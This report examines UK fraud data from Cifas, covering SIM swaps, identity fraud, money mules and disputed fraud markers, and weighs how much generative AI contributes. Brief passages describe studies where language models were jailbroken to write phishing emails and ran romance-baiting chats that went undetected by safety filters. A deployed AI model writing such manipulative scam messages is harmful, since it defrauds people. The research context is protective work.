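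The 4,109 SIM swaps were about 10% of all takeovers in the first half of 2026 and about 2% of all cases in the database. Infosecurity Magazine described the 10% as a share of all cases, but 10% of all cases would be about 22,000 SIM swaps.

Better reporting probably explains part of the 2024 rise in SIM-swap filings. Cavaglieri found that victims' reports to Action Fraud, then the police reporting service, rose by 129% that year, while filings by Cifas members rose at least tenfold. If SIM swapping itself had grown tenfold, victims' reports should have risen by much more. Archer also mentions evidence of underreporting in the telecoms sector, so phone companies may have started to file cases they had previously left out. The losses that victims reported to Action Fraud rose by only 26%, to £5.4 million, so the average loss per report fell by almost half.

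In 2026, SIM swaps rose by about 3,300 compared with the first half of 2025, while takeovers of phone accounts as a whole probably fell. Criminals may have switched from ordering handsets to stealing numbers. Some of the rise may instead come from members recording cases as SIM swaps that they used to file under another reason.

### How much of this needs AI?

Criminals were taking over accounts long before generative AI. Cifas counted facility takeovers in 2016, when only 30% of them took place online, according to Action Fraud (2017). In October 2026, Business Today's *₹2.54 crore crypto heist, Dubai holidays and gold plated teeth* (2026) reported that a 25-year-old British man had been sentenced to two and a half years for SIM swap fraud involving roughly £200,000 in cryptocurrency. The case began in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, when the phone company BT noticed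 unauthorised activity affecting its systems.

Cifas says that criminals taking over accounts have used AI to improve their messages and to automate attacks on passwords. Better messages could make phishing more effective. It is less clear what AI adds to the password attacks, because ordinary programs could already try lists of leaked logins, a method called credential stuffing. Cifas's 2024 release didn't mention AI when it described the bots that attacked online shops. Takeovers of shopping accounts then fell by 62% in early 2025, when AI tools were widely available. If AI had made password attacks much more powerful by then, it evidently wasn't enough to overcome the shops' better defences. AI may have contributed to the rebound in 2026, but Cifas doesn't say how many attacks used it.

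Cifas attributed the 38% rise in SIM swaps in 2025 to the availability of stolen personal data and "increasingly automated attack methods", which need not involve AI. In the cases Cavaglieri describes, the criminals succeeded because email accounts were poorly protected and phone companies made mistakes. Nothing she describes suggests that the criminals needed AI, though victims rarely learn what tools were used.

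The most specific claim about AI and takeovers concerns fake voices. Rowe reports that some businesses had encountered fake audio used to answer security questions, and Which? relays a warning from Cifas about criminals using it to fool call centres. Fake audio would help a criminal who has to phone a company posing as a customer of a different age or sex. But a criminal who logs in to a website with a stolen password doesn't need to imitate the customer's voice, and Action Fraud's analysis of a sample of 1,000 SIM swap reports from five years found a substantial rise in 2024 in criminals getting into victims' phone accounts online.

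## How is identity fraud committed, and what does generative AI add?

Criminals commit identity fraud by applying for credit cards, bank accounts or phone contracts in the name of a real person whose details they have stolen, or under a synthetic identity, which is wholly or partly invented. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video, makes it easier to trick people into giving up their details and to forge the evidence that supports an application. It helps much less with the records that lenders look up themselves.

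### Real people and invented ones

An impostor who uses a real person's identity needs accurate details, because the lender compares them with its own sources. Which?'s *Rise in criminals opening mobile and savings accounts in victims’ names* describes how someone opened a Virgin Mobile account in the name of a victim called Elaine. Virgin Media closed the account without charging her and corrected her credit file. It is unclear how the criminal got her details, but Cifas said one common method is to phone people and offer them an upgrade or a discount on a new handset.

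Some impostors use the identities of people who are unlikely to notice. In the first half of 2025, Cifas reported a 109% rise in identity fraud related to gambling, where criminals had used dead people's identities. It also reported an 88% rise in public sector fraud, especially in driving licence applications that gave a victim's previous address. The public sector rise started from a low base, since Cifas members filed only 300 identity fraud cases in public services in all of 2024.

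Cifas warned in the same release that people were selling their own identities to criminals, usually because someone had promised them an attractive financial opportunity. The seller may then be liable for loans the criminal takes out.

Criminals can also commit identity fraud with genuine documents, without forging anything. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) describes the case of Yara, who paid £10,000 in deposits and rent to someone posing as a landlord. The criminal had once stayed in the property and stolen the real landlord's documents, then used them to deceive the law firm that drafted the agreement.

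Synthetic identities are hard to count because there may be no victim who receives an unexpected bill and complains. If the invented customer borrows £5,000 and disappears, the lender may mistake this for an ordinary unpaid debt and never file a fraud case.

The credit reference agency Experian, which sells identity checks, considers synthetic identities common. In the UK applications that its data-sharing groups processed in 2025, identity fraud made up 71% of confirmed fraud cases. The largest filing reason within identity fraud, at 55%, was "ID Theft – Other", which Experian describes as largely synthetic or false identities. A category called "other" is weak evidence for such a specific claim, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the 35% fall in false identity filings that Cifas reported in early 2026. The two organisations may be labelling similar cases differently.

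### What impostors applied for, and in whose names

Impostors targeted plastic cards (credit, debit and store cards) more than any other product in 2025, but the biggest increases were in bank accounts and insurance. The 2024 figures in the table come from an analysis of Cifas data by GBG, an identity-checking company, reported in Digital Journal's *Plastic card fraud ranked as the leading identity scam in the UK*. For 2025, the exact figures for cards and insurance come from the Express newspaper, as repeated in law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Expert comment* (2026), and the rounded figure for bank accounts comes from Cifas. The row for other products is the total minus the other rows.

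| Product | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plastic cards | 94,111 | 87,818 | −7% |
| Bank accounts | 57,944 | over 63,000 | +10% |
| Insurance | 13,108 | 16,461 | +26% |
| Other products | about 84,300 | about 74,000 | about −12% |
| All identity fraud | 249,417 | 242,003 | −3% |

Identity fraud involving plastic cards must have fallen in 2025, although Biometric Update listed cards among the sectors where it rose. Biometric Update also reported that cards made up 36% of identity fraud that year, and they had made up 38% of a larger total in 2024. The mistake makes the rest of its list, including the rise at phone companies, a little less reliable.

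Within banking, Biometric Update reported a 455% rise for instant and easy-access accounts. These savings accounts offer no credit to steal, so criminals probably want them for receiving and moving stolen money, as money mules do with accounts in their own names.

Identity fraud rose 38.7% between 2017 and 2025, according to Irwin Mitchell. That implies about 174,500 cases in 2017. All of that growth had happened by the 2022 peak, before most people had used generative AI.

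Cards then drove the increase in the first half of 2026. Payment Expert reported 59,747 identity fraud cases involving plastic cards, up 33% on a year earlier, and 10,604 involving loans, up 49%. That is almost 15,000 more card cases and about 3,500 more loan cases. Identity fraud as a whole rose by only about 11,000 cases, so cases involving other products must have fallen by more than 7,000 in total.

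Identity fraud involving bank accounts was among the types that fell, by 7% to 23,382 cases. That figure may leave out some kinds of account, because it would put the combined share of cards and bank accounts at 64% of identity fraud, while Cifas reported 68%.

People aged 61 and over are the most common victims. They accounted for a quarter of cases in 2024, and Cifas said they were still the largest group in early 2026. Many have long credit histories and few debts, which would make an application in their names look attractive to a lender. Cases rose fastest among people aged 21 to 30, by 32% compared with 9% for all ages. Cifas linked this to criminals approaching young people online, particularly on social media.

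### How a lender checks an application

Criminals committed 86% of identity fraud through online channels in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Cifas reveals ‘staggering’ identity fraud rates for UK, Entrust examines global trends*. The lender usually doesn't meet the applicant, so it has to check their identity in other ways.

Suppose a criminal applies for a credit card as Margaret, a 67-year-old in Derby whose name, address and date of birth leaked in a data breach. The lender compares these details with records at a credit reference agency, which keeps people's borrowing histories, and searches the National Fraud Database. This data match shows the lender that a woman called Margaret lives at that address and pays her bills on time, but not whether she sent the application.

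The criminal can pass this check without AI, because the details are correct. Lenders often decide on credit card applications within minutes and don't always ask for more evidence, which may be one reason criminals favour credit cards.

A synthetic identity is less likely to pass the data match. The credit reference agency has no record of an invented person, and many lenders will refuse an applicant for that reason alone. Some criminals therefore spend months building a credit history, starting with small accounts that they pay off on time. They then borrow as much as they can and disappear.

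A criminal could use AI to write consistent life stories for a hundred identities like Daniel's, with matching CVs, emails and social media posts. In March 2026 Cifas's director of intelligence, Stephen Dalton, predicted more use of AI to build "credible, long-term profiles". But a chatbot can't create a three-year record of loan repayments at a credit reference agency, so the criminal still needs time and some money for each identity, even if the writing costs almost nothing.

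The lender may ask for a document and then a picture of the applicant's face if it has doubts or the product is riskier. Image and video generators threaten these checks most directly.

#### Faked documents

The lender asks for a passport or driving licence to confirm who the applicant is, or for a payslip or bank statement to confirm their income or address. Software or a member of staff then looks for signs of editing, such as mismatched fonts or figures that don't add up.

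Criminals faked documents long before generative AI. The National Assessment Centre (2026), the part of the National Crime Agency (NCA) that analyses threats from serious crime, lists "ID generation kits" among the tools for sale on Telegram and the dark web.

Reused templates, such as those that Cifas members noticed in 2024, help analysts catch forgers. A forger could remove that clue by using an image generator to make a different payslip for each applicant, with a different employer and different figures. The generator could also help forgers with poor editing skills avoid obvious mistakes.

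Lenders can use some checks that don't depend on how convincing a document looks. A modern passport has a chip with data that the issuing government has digitally signed, and a forger can't reproduce that signature with an image generator. This check only works if the lender reads the chip, and many accept a photograph of the page instead. A lender can also check a payslip by phoning the employer or, with the customer's permission, by looking at payments into their bank account. Cifas hasn't published how many false documents pass verification checks, or how many of those were made with AI.

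#### Faked faces

Many firms ask for a selfie or a short video to check that the document belongs to the person applying. Software compares the face with the photo on the document. In a liveness check, it also looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, for example by asking the applicant to turn their head.

A criminal can try to pass both parts with a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Before deepfakes, the criminal in the example would have needed a woman who looked like Margaret, or a document with someone else's photo on it. Now he might put Margaret's face over his own in a video. Lipson reported that Cifas had warned of threats including deepfake videos and fake identity documents.

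The fake must resemble the document photo, respond to the on-screen instructions and get past software that looks for generated video, all at the same time. If the criminal has no picture of Margaret, he also needs a forged document showing the same face as the fake. Buying an identity from someone willing to sell it is easier, because the seller can supply a genuine document and their own live face.

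According to Veriff, which sells identity checks, about one in 25 checks worldwide in 2025 involved impersonation, a stable proportion (The Payments Association, *Identity risk is now a payments problem*). Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin (2025), executives at Veriff's competitor Sumsub, wrote that identity fraud was declining worldwide while AI tools made attacks much more complex.

These figures cover only the frauds that each company caught among its own customers' applicants. Both companies sell fraud checks and so have a commercial reason to report growing fraud, yet one found no growth and the other found a decline. Their claims about complexity are harder to judge, because "complex" can mean many things and more complex attacks are also good for sales.

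#### Cloned voices

A cloned voice is more useful against a call centre than against an online application form. It may also fool the software some banks use to recognise customers by voice, if the criminal has a recording of the customer.

A criminal who cloned someone's voice would still need the answers to the security questions. Voice cloning therefore supplements stolen data, and is more relevant to account takeover than to identity fraud. Cifas has passed on members' reports of audio fakes, but these don't show how often the fakes worked.

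Criminals also use cloned voices and deepfake video to deceive people directly. According to the National Assessment Centre, in February 2024 criminals recreated a company's employees in a virtual meeting and persuaded a finance worker to transfer £20 million. Because the worker made the payment, the criminals didn't have to pass a lender's identity check.

### Do AI-written messages fool more people?

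Before applying in someone else's name, an impostor needs that person's details, and phishing is one way to get them. A phishing email has to get past the provider's spam filter and then convince the victim. *Looking Ahead*, by TransUnion, another credit reference agency that sells fraud checks, describes AI-written scam messages as localised, highly believable and free of spelling mistakes. Criminals who write poor English can now send messages in good English, so warnings to look out for bad spelling have become less useful.

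Researchers have measured this effect more thoroughly than any of the others. In an early experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people recruited mainly around universities (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to its target. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know the researchers would track whether they clicked a link.

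The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25:

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and used it to write them an individual email. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The human experts wrote one email about a research collaboration and sent it to their whole group.

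The AI only matched the experts, even though it personalised each email and they did not. Its main advantage was saving labour. The researchers estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when criminals target large audiences, because nobody has to research each victim by hand.

The groups were too small for precise comparisons. In a group of 25, a result of 54% is compatible with a true click rate of about 35% to 72%. The models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also two years old. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates in a journal, so it isn't a second experiment.

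In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from two community groups in California. They sent each person one to three emails, 268 in total, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. One email offered a free coffee at a charity event.

This is much lower than the 54% in the first trial, but the two are hard to compare. The older volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and got several within a few days, which may have made them more wary. The example email used little more than the recipient's name, while the earlier AI emails drew on people's work and interests. The trial also had no group that received human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people, but not whether it fools more of them than human-written phishing does.

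*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) later tested personalised phishing on a much larger group of about 7,700 people. Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) gives the exact number as 7,741 and identifies them as employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The researchers started with only email addresses, which they used as search terms to find public information about people's jobs, interests and affiliations. A language model then used this information to write the messages.

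Personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to a summary of the study by Phishing Tackle, an anti-phishing company. At that price, 10,000 tailored emails would cost about $300. Criminals used to reserve such emails for people like finance directors, who could approve large payments, but they can now afford to target people with much less money to steal.

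This is the best evidence that AI can make a step in fraud cheaper and more effective, but it may overstate the effect on ordinary bank customers. Searching for a university employee's email address often turns up a public page with their job and research interests, while searching for a retired bus driver's may turn up nothing. Criminals with data from a breach would have other details to use, such as the bus driver's recent purchases.

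After clicking, the victim still has to type in something useful, and the criminal then has to get an application past a lender or a payment past a bank. One participant in the California trial, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. If AI triples the number of people who click, criminals may collect three times as many sets of details, but identity fraud may not triple.

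#### What fraud kits add

Criminals can also buy much of what they need. A phishing kit is a ready-made package for imitating a company and collecting what its customers type in. The Home Office describes "fraud-as-a-service" subscriptions that let people with little technical skill commit fraud.

Kits make up for a buyer's lack of skill, but they don't overcome any particular identity check. A buyer might get a fake bank website from one seller and document templates from another, then use a language model to write the messages. Kits existed before generative AI, which adds fresh, fluent text for each target. But a popular kit leaves similar traces wherever criminals use it, as the repeated document templates did. Buyers also still need a way to collect the card or handset, or an account to move the money into.

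### Can AI keep up a long scam conversation?

Some scams, such as romance baiting, take days or weeks. A criminal befriends someone online and wins their trust before asking for money. This used to be slow because one person can hold only so many conversations at once.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI can do the work. Participants chatted for a week with two partners, without being told that one was an AI. Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from real scam playbooks and victims' chats. At the end, the researchers measured how much participants trusted each partner and whether they would do a task that partner requested.

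*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on how AI manipulates people's decisions, reports that 46% of people complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's. Popular safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, perhaps because a friendly chat about someone's day looks much the same whatever the motive.

Unlike the first phishing trial, this one found that AI did better than people, and by a large margin. Each participant talked to both partners, so differences in how trusting participants were can't explain the margin. But the participants had joined a study about how people form relationships online, and agreeing to a task in a study is a much smaller step than sending a stranger your savings. Experienced scammers might also do better than the study's human partners.

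If the result holds outside the study, it matters more for romance and investment scams than for identity fraud, though someone who trusts an online partner may also send them a photo of their own passport. None of these trials tested cloned voices, forged documents or faked faces, so the evidence on those comes mostly from investigators' reports.

### What the National Assessment Centre concluded

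The National Assessment Centre published its fraud assessment for 2025 in March 2026, three days before Cifas published its annual figures. Most of the assessment's judgements use standard terms for probability. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "likely" means about 55% to 75%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

| Judgement | Stated likelihood |
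| --- | --- |
| Criminals will increasingly adopt generative AI for fraud | almost certain |
| Generative AI affects fraud more than any other form of AI | highly likely |
| Criminals adapt their use of it to the victim and the type of fraud | highly likely |
| Language models, used with phishing kits, are helping phishing to grow significantly in volume and sophistication | highly likely |
| Phishing is the most common first method that organised criminals use against UK people and businesses | likely |
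| Criminals currently use generative AI to enhance existing threats, not to create entirely new ones | none stated |

The assessment also reports that organised criminals use AI-generated material to create fake identities for bank and mobile phone applications. This supports Cifas's claim that AI plays a part in identity fraud, but includes no estimate of how large that part is.

The likelihood terms don't measure how common AI is in fraud. It can be almost certain that criminals will use more AI even if they use it in only a small share of frauds now. The centre cites the NCA's own 2025 papers for its judgements on generative AI and gives no count of cases. The Home Office's strategy, published the same month, describes AI in very similar terms and seems to draw on the same work, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent evidence.

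The judgement about phishing fits the experiments best, since Czybik and colleagues found that personalised messages could be cheap and effective. The centre's view that AI enhances existing threats also fits how identity fraud works. Most identity fraud methods, from stolen details to edited payslips, are older than generative AI, and an impostor with Margaret's real details may get a credit card without using AI.

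## Who is recorded for misusing their own account, and can the record be wrong?

The customer is the suspect in a case of misuse of facility, unlike in an identity fraud or takeover case, where the customer is usually the victim. Many of these suspects are money mules. Some mules don't realise that they are moving stolen money, and firms should not file cases against them. Firms sometimes do, and the Financial Ombudsman Service has made several firms remove the record, which most people call a Cifas marker.

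### Misuse that isn't muling

Misuse of facility also includes borrowing with no intention of repaying. Someone might get a credit card with a £4,000 limit, spend all of it in two weeks and never make a payment. The bank needs evidence that they planned this, because a customer who falls behind after losing their job hasn't committed fraud. Borrowing this way is a form of first-party fraud, the industry's term for fraud people commit in their own names. In a survey that Cifas published in January 2025, 48% of adults thought it "reasonable" to commit first-party fraud.

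Cifas's release on the 2025 figures gives a number for only one filing reason within misuse, the new one for muling, which made up about 21% of cases. The other cases include unpaid borrowing and probably mules whom firms recorded under older labels. Firms can change a label later. The ombudsman Sandra Quinn noted in *DRN-5763828* (2026) that Virgin Money had amended a customer's marker to show that he was a money mule.

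### How stolen money passes through mule accounts

Suppose a man pays £3,000 for a van he saw online, and the van doesn't exist. If the money is still in the account he paid when he realises the next morning, the banks may be able to freeze it. So the criminals tell the account holder to send it on at once, perhaps £1,400 to each of two other accounts, and to keep £200. The holders of those two accounts then withdraw the money as cash, buy cryptocurrency with it or send it abroad.

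Banks call the person who received the victim's payment a first-generation mule, and the next two people to receive the money second-generation mules. The FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025) reports that most firms investigated alerts about first-generation mules but responded less to alerts about later ones, even when the signs of risk were clear.

More than half of the money that enters mule accounts leaves within an hour, mostly through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant bank transfer system. Neopay's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports this finding from the Royal United Services Institute, a security think tank that analysed Lloyds Bank data. The think tank's paper, *Following the Fraud*, adds that digital banks, payment firms and other newcomers receive a disproportionate share of the money that known mules send on.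 The data come from one bank, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

Criminals need accounts like these for almost any fraud that ends in a bank transfer, whether or not they use AI. A scammer who clones a voice still has to give the victim an account number, and his own would lead the police to him. He doesn't need a mule if the fraud gets him goods, such as a handset on someone else's phone contract, or gets him cryptocurrency directly.

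Criminals can also open accounts in the names of strangers or invented people, as Lipson described in the 2023 Which? investigation *Locked out*. Cifas members would file these cases as identity fraud. If AI made such accounts much easier to open, gangs might need fewer recruits, and misuse cases could fall while fraud rose.

### How criminals recruit mules

Some recruiters offer payment or gifts, according to Cifas' *Tackling money mule abuse of the financial sector* (2023). In its release on the 2025 figures, Cifas said others disguise the request through job scams, "business opportunities" and overpayment for items sold online.

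In a job scam, the new employee might "process payments" by receiving money from supposed customers, keeping part of it as salary and forwarding the rest. People who aren't looking for work can be caught by an overpayment scam. A buyer sends £600 for a £100 bicycle, claims it was a mistake and asks the seller to forward the extra £500 to another account. The £600 came from a fraud victim, so the seller has unknowingly helped to launder £500 of it.

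*Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Home Office, examined how mules are recruited. The researchers surveyed 208 people who had indicated in screening questions that they would be willing to move money for someone. Of these, 99 had already done so, in 251 activities. The request came by email in 29% of the activities, by text or messaging app in 24% and by word of mouth in 18%. Social media posts, direct messages and online adverts together accounted for 26%, although professionals who deal with mules often told the researchers that social media was the main route. In 80% of the activities, the mule knew the person who asked, though sometimes only online.

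The researchers also interviewed nine former mules, none of whom had known they were laundering money. One thought they had a job distributing stock, but only money arrived. Another took what looked like a digital marketing job, moved the company's money through a cryptocurrency account and invested about £40,000 of their own, which they didn't get back. The survey wasn't representative, and the interviews reveal very little about people who become mules deliberately.

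Many mules may not know the law. In a poll of 2,233 people in March 2024, only 18% recognised three descriptions of muling as illegal, and only 12% of those aged 16 to 24 did. One described a woman who takes a job as a "money transfer agent" and opens a new personal account for it, and just 41% said this was illegal.

People under 30 accounted for 57% of mule cases in the first half of 2026, and people under 21 for 17%. Recruiters target young people, but the percentages also depend on which cases firms choose to file, and some firms have left out certain age groups.

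### How many mules are there?

Banks identify far more mules than they file. The available figures count quite different things:

| Period | Number | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 194,084 | Mules whose accounts 25 firms closed |
| 2024 | over 225,000 | People identified as mules, according to FCA data |
| 2024 | over 34,000 | Database filings with signs of muling |
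| 2025 | over 22,000 | Database filings under the new muling reason |
| January to June 2026 | over 13,000 | Database filings linked to muling, probably under the new reason |

The FCA's 2024 figure, reported by Neopay, was 23% higher than the previous year's. The 34,000 filings in 2024 would be only 15% of that figure, whereas firms in the FCA's earlier data filed 37% of their mules. Firms may have become more reluctant to file, but the newer figure probably also covers more firms, since the earlier data works out at only about 111,000 mules a year.

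Neopay also reports that filings to Cifas fell by 17% in the first half of 2025. This must refer to mule filings, because total filings rose slightly. If half of the 34,000 mule cases in 2024 came in the first six months, a 17% fall would mean about 14,000 in the first half of 2025. That is nearly twice the roughly 7,700 implied by the 69% rise Cifas later reported. The gap is further evidence that the 69% figure compares only cases under the new label.

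Most of the 17% fall was among people under 30. According to Neopay, analysts attribute it to guidance that encouraged firms to treat vulnerable customers more carefully. Firms will report fewer young mules if they follow this guidance, and more if they respond to the FCA's demand to file every valid case.

### What a marker does to a person

For up to six years, other Cifas members can see the marker when the person applies for a bank account, a mortgage or a phone contract. The FCA found that firms were following the rule against automatic refusals and referring applicants with markers for an individual risk assessment. Jeremy Asher, a critic of the system, told The Independent in 2023 that many organisations use automated processes and "just won't look behind it". Both may be right, since the FCA looked at 13 firms that provide payment accounts and Asher was talking about applications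 in general.

Lipson found that firms don't have to tell customers about a marker, so some people discover it only after several rejections, which can also hurt their credit scores. She wrote that a marker doesn't appear on a credit report, but one former mule interviewed by Jeffreson and colleagues found "misuse of facilities" on theirs. Asking Cifas is safer than relying on a credit report. Cifas doesn't charge and must answer within a month.

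Another interviewee with a marker had to stay with the same mortgage lender to avoid a credit check, and paid more as a result. This person said they would have been homeless if they hadn't already bought a home.

Of the 99 mules in the survey, 30% said nothing had happened to them, 13% had lost a bank account and 9% had struggled to open a new one. Only 3% said the police had arrested or charged them, so a mule is more likely to face a penalty from a bank than from a court.

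### Two ombudsman decisions

Jeffreson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of money mule. Complicit mules know the money is illegal, witting mules suspect it or ignore obvious warning signs, and unwitting mules have no idea. Firms are not allowed to record unwitting mules, because they must show that the customer at least knew the money might be criminal. Two complaints about the online bank Monzo show how hard it can be to tell the difference.

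In August 2024, £165 arrived in the Monzo account of Mr B, who was 17. He sent £105 to someone else and £60 to his own account at another bank. Monzo then received a report that the money came from a Snapchat scam, in which a buyer had paid for clothes and trainers but never received them. It closed the account and filed a marker. Monzo argued that Mr B had opened the account only seven days before the payment, had kept £60, had communicated on Snapchat and had made the transfers himself. It also saw no evidence that anyone had forced him to open the account.

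Mr B's mother said that people had pressured him and that he hadn't understood the consequences. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5813514* (2026), ombudsman Tony Massiah pointed out that the facts Monzo relied on were also what you would expect if she was right. A boy being used by others would also open an account and follow instructions. Massiah gave weight to the family's consistent story, Mr B's age and an NHS letter confirming that he was autistic. Monzo had understood that he was still waiting for an assessment. Massiah called the decision a narrow one, but told Monzo to remove the marker and pay £200 compensation.

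The Financial Ombudsman Service rejected the other complaint in *DRN-5732646* (2025). Mr K had held his Monzo account for about three weeks when £600 arrived from someone who thought they were buying tickets. He sent £520 on through a money transfer service and kept £80. When Monzo asked about the payment, he said it came from a cryptocurrency trade and uploaded a screenshot that showed no transaction. After Monzo closed his account, he said that a friend of a friend had asked him to send the money abroad. He also said he was new to the UK and hadn't known about the fraud.

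Mr K gave the ombudsman service part of a group chat, but didn't hand over the rest when the investigator asked for it. In the part he shared, he asked what he should say the money was for, and someone told him to say cryptocurrency. The ombudsman, Katherine Jones, accepted that he had been following orders to some extent. But he had been willing to tell his bank what was probably a lie about money from a stranger, and she concluded that he most likely knew he was acting as a money mule.

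Mr B and Mr K did much the same thing. Both had new accounts and followed other people's instructions, and Mr B kept 36% of the money, compared with Mr K's 13%. But Mr K's false story was evidence of what he knew, and Monzo had no similar evidence against Mr B.

### What does the bank have to prove?

In its guide *Fraud markers*, the ombudsman service asks firms for any fraud reports from other banks and the firm's reasons for thinking the customer was involved and not just an innocent party. HSBC couldn't produce the fraud report in *DRN-5972798* (2026), a complaint about a payment of £13,156. The customer had waited five months to contact HSBC about the marker, and even longer to produce an invoice for the equipment he said he had sold. The ombudsman found this puzzling but still ordered HSBC to remove the marker, because the bank needed evidence to support it.

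Suspicion isn't enough either. In *DRN-5778011* (2026), two people paid a customer of Monese, a payment account provider, and later reported the payments as fraud. He said they were friends repaying cash loans, but he had no proof of the loans. The ombudsman suspected that the friends were doing something dishonest, but found too little evidence that the customer knew he was receiving stolen money.

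Other customers lost largely because they had no convincing evidence. A Revolut customer, Miss M, said in *DRN-6260862* (2026) that she had taken a job liking social media posts, which turned into a job forwarding payments. She couldn't show her messages with the recruiter because the app let him delete them for both sides. She said she had become suspicious and blocked him, but then forwarded more money on his instructions because of earlier threats. The ombudsman decided that even if she had been innocent at first, she most likely knew by then that the money was illegitimate.

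In *DRN-6130608* (2026), another Revolut customer said a small payment with the reference "bike parts" was a loan for food, arranged by a friend. She had forwarded the money the same day. The ombudsman held that neither the size of the payment nor whether she had gained anything mattered, and wasn't persuaded she was unwitting. In *DRN-5905751* (2026), a TSB customer said he had withdrawn cash as a favour to a friend. Another bank had already closed his account over an almost identical payment, which counted against him.

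The bank formally has to prove its case, but in practice a customer who has received stolen money may need good evidence of their innocence. This is hard to produce if their recruiter has deleted the messages.

The test of knowledge also varies. Jones looked for deliberate dishonesty in Mr K's case. In Miss M's, she asked whether the customer was aware, or "ought to have reasonably been" aware, that the money might be illegitimate. A naive person who believes in a fake job and misses signs that others would have spotted might fail the second test without having been dishonest.

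### How often are markers wrong?

The ombudsman service told Lipson that it had received at least 1,155 complaints mentioning Cifas in a year and was upholding 31% of such complaints, which would be about 360. That is close to the rate for all complaints to the service, which was 34% in 2024/25 and 30% in 2025/26, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

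Cifas replied to Lipson that very few cases were overturned compared with the 409,000 that members recorded in 2022. This comparison makes overturned cases look too rare, because about 277,000 of the 409,000 were identity frauds, in which the customer is usually the victim. Asher used the same 409,000 as a count of fraud markers, which greatly overstates the number of people under suspicion.

The 70,000 misuse cases of 2022 are a better basis, and 360 is about 0.5% of them. This is a rough figure because some complaints concerned older markers or other types of case. It probably also understates the error rate, because it leaves out people who never found out about their marker, who gave up, or whose bank removed it without the ombudsman's help.

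Lipson counted 375,000 live misuse markers in June 2023. Members filed about 402,000 misuse cases between 2021 and 2025, so there are probably more live markers now. Even a low error rate could affect a few thousand people.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from lawyers who charge for challenging markers. Tim Thomas is a director of Richardson Lissack, which represents 40 to 60 clients a year in disputes over markers and account closures. He told Lipson that firms have "almost unfettered power" to record markers and that nobody scrutinises Cifas. He also described "a degree of racial profiling", in which banks misread the informal but legitimate ways some of his Nigerian clients moved business money. He may well be right about those clients, but people who hire a lawyer over a marker are not a fair sample of everyone who has one.

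Another law firm, Gherson, wrote in *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud* (2026) that more and more people were approaching it about wrongly applied markers, but gave no number. It said customers who had kept to their bank's terms and all relevant rules should have good grounds to challenge a marker. In the ombudsman decisions, though, the main question was what the customer knew about the money.

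Which? doesn't have the same commercial interest, and it was also concerned that some banks were wrongly giving customers markers. Lipson nevertheless wrote that firms apply most markers correctly.

Cifas advises people to avoid companies that charge a fee and claim to guarantee a marker's removal. Complaining is free. The customer first complains to the firm that filed the marker and can then ask for an independent review, as Cifas' *Complaints Form* explains. After that, the customer can go to the ombudsman, which can rule only on the firm's conduct, not on Cifas.

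Cifas was already checking samples of members' evidence in 2023, so Thomas's claim that there is no scrutiny was too strong even then. The FCA has since carried out its own review. It found that firms had met the standard of proof and investigated thoroughly in the cases they had filed, but it was more critical of their decisions not to file.

The FCA found one weakness that could lead to wrongful markers. In most instances, firms did not mention vulnerabilities already on a customer's record when they concluded an investigation. Mr B won his case largely because of his age and autism. A reviewer who saw only Monzo's original file might have approved the marker, because the letter confirming his diagnosis came nine months after the payment.

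## How much of the fraud involved AI?

Neither Cifas's releases nor press accounts of its full report give a count of the 2025 cases that involved AI. The closest British figure comes from the police. In the year to March 2026, 956 people named AI as a factor, fewer than one in 300 of those who reported a fraud or cyber crime. The real share is probably much higher, because most victims can't tell whether AI was used, but nobody has good evidence of how much higher.

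### What Cifas and the press claimed

Cifas's chief executive based his remark about AI "accelerating" crime on its "data and intelligence" together. In the same release, Cifas wrote that the scale of fraud "continues to accelerate", but its totals grew more slowly each time, by 13% in 2024, 6% in 2025 and a little over 1% in the first half of 2026. The chief executive may have meant something narrower, for example that a criminal can now forge a payslip in a minute instead of an hour, which could be true even if it added no cases to the database.

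When Cifas launched the previous edition a year earlier, the trade magazine Claims Magazine also cited AI, reporting that "AI-driven scams and identity fraud" had contributed to the 421,000 cases of 2024. But account takeover drove the rise that year, while misuse of facility drove the rise in 2025. AI could have contributed to both, but this needs separate evidence because AI could be offered as an explanation for a rise in any type of fraud.

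Biometric Update said that generative AI fuelled identity fraud, citing the full Fraudscape report. Its article includes figures from the report as specific as the increase for one kind of savings account, but none for AI. A news site about identity technology would probably have printed a figure for AI if the report had contained one. Lipson, writing for Which?, put the line "AI has made financial crime almost effortless" above her article on the same figures, also without a figure for AI.

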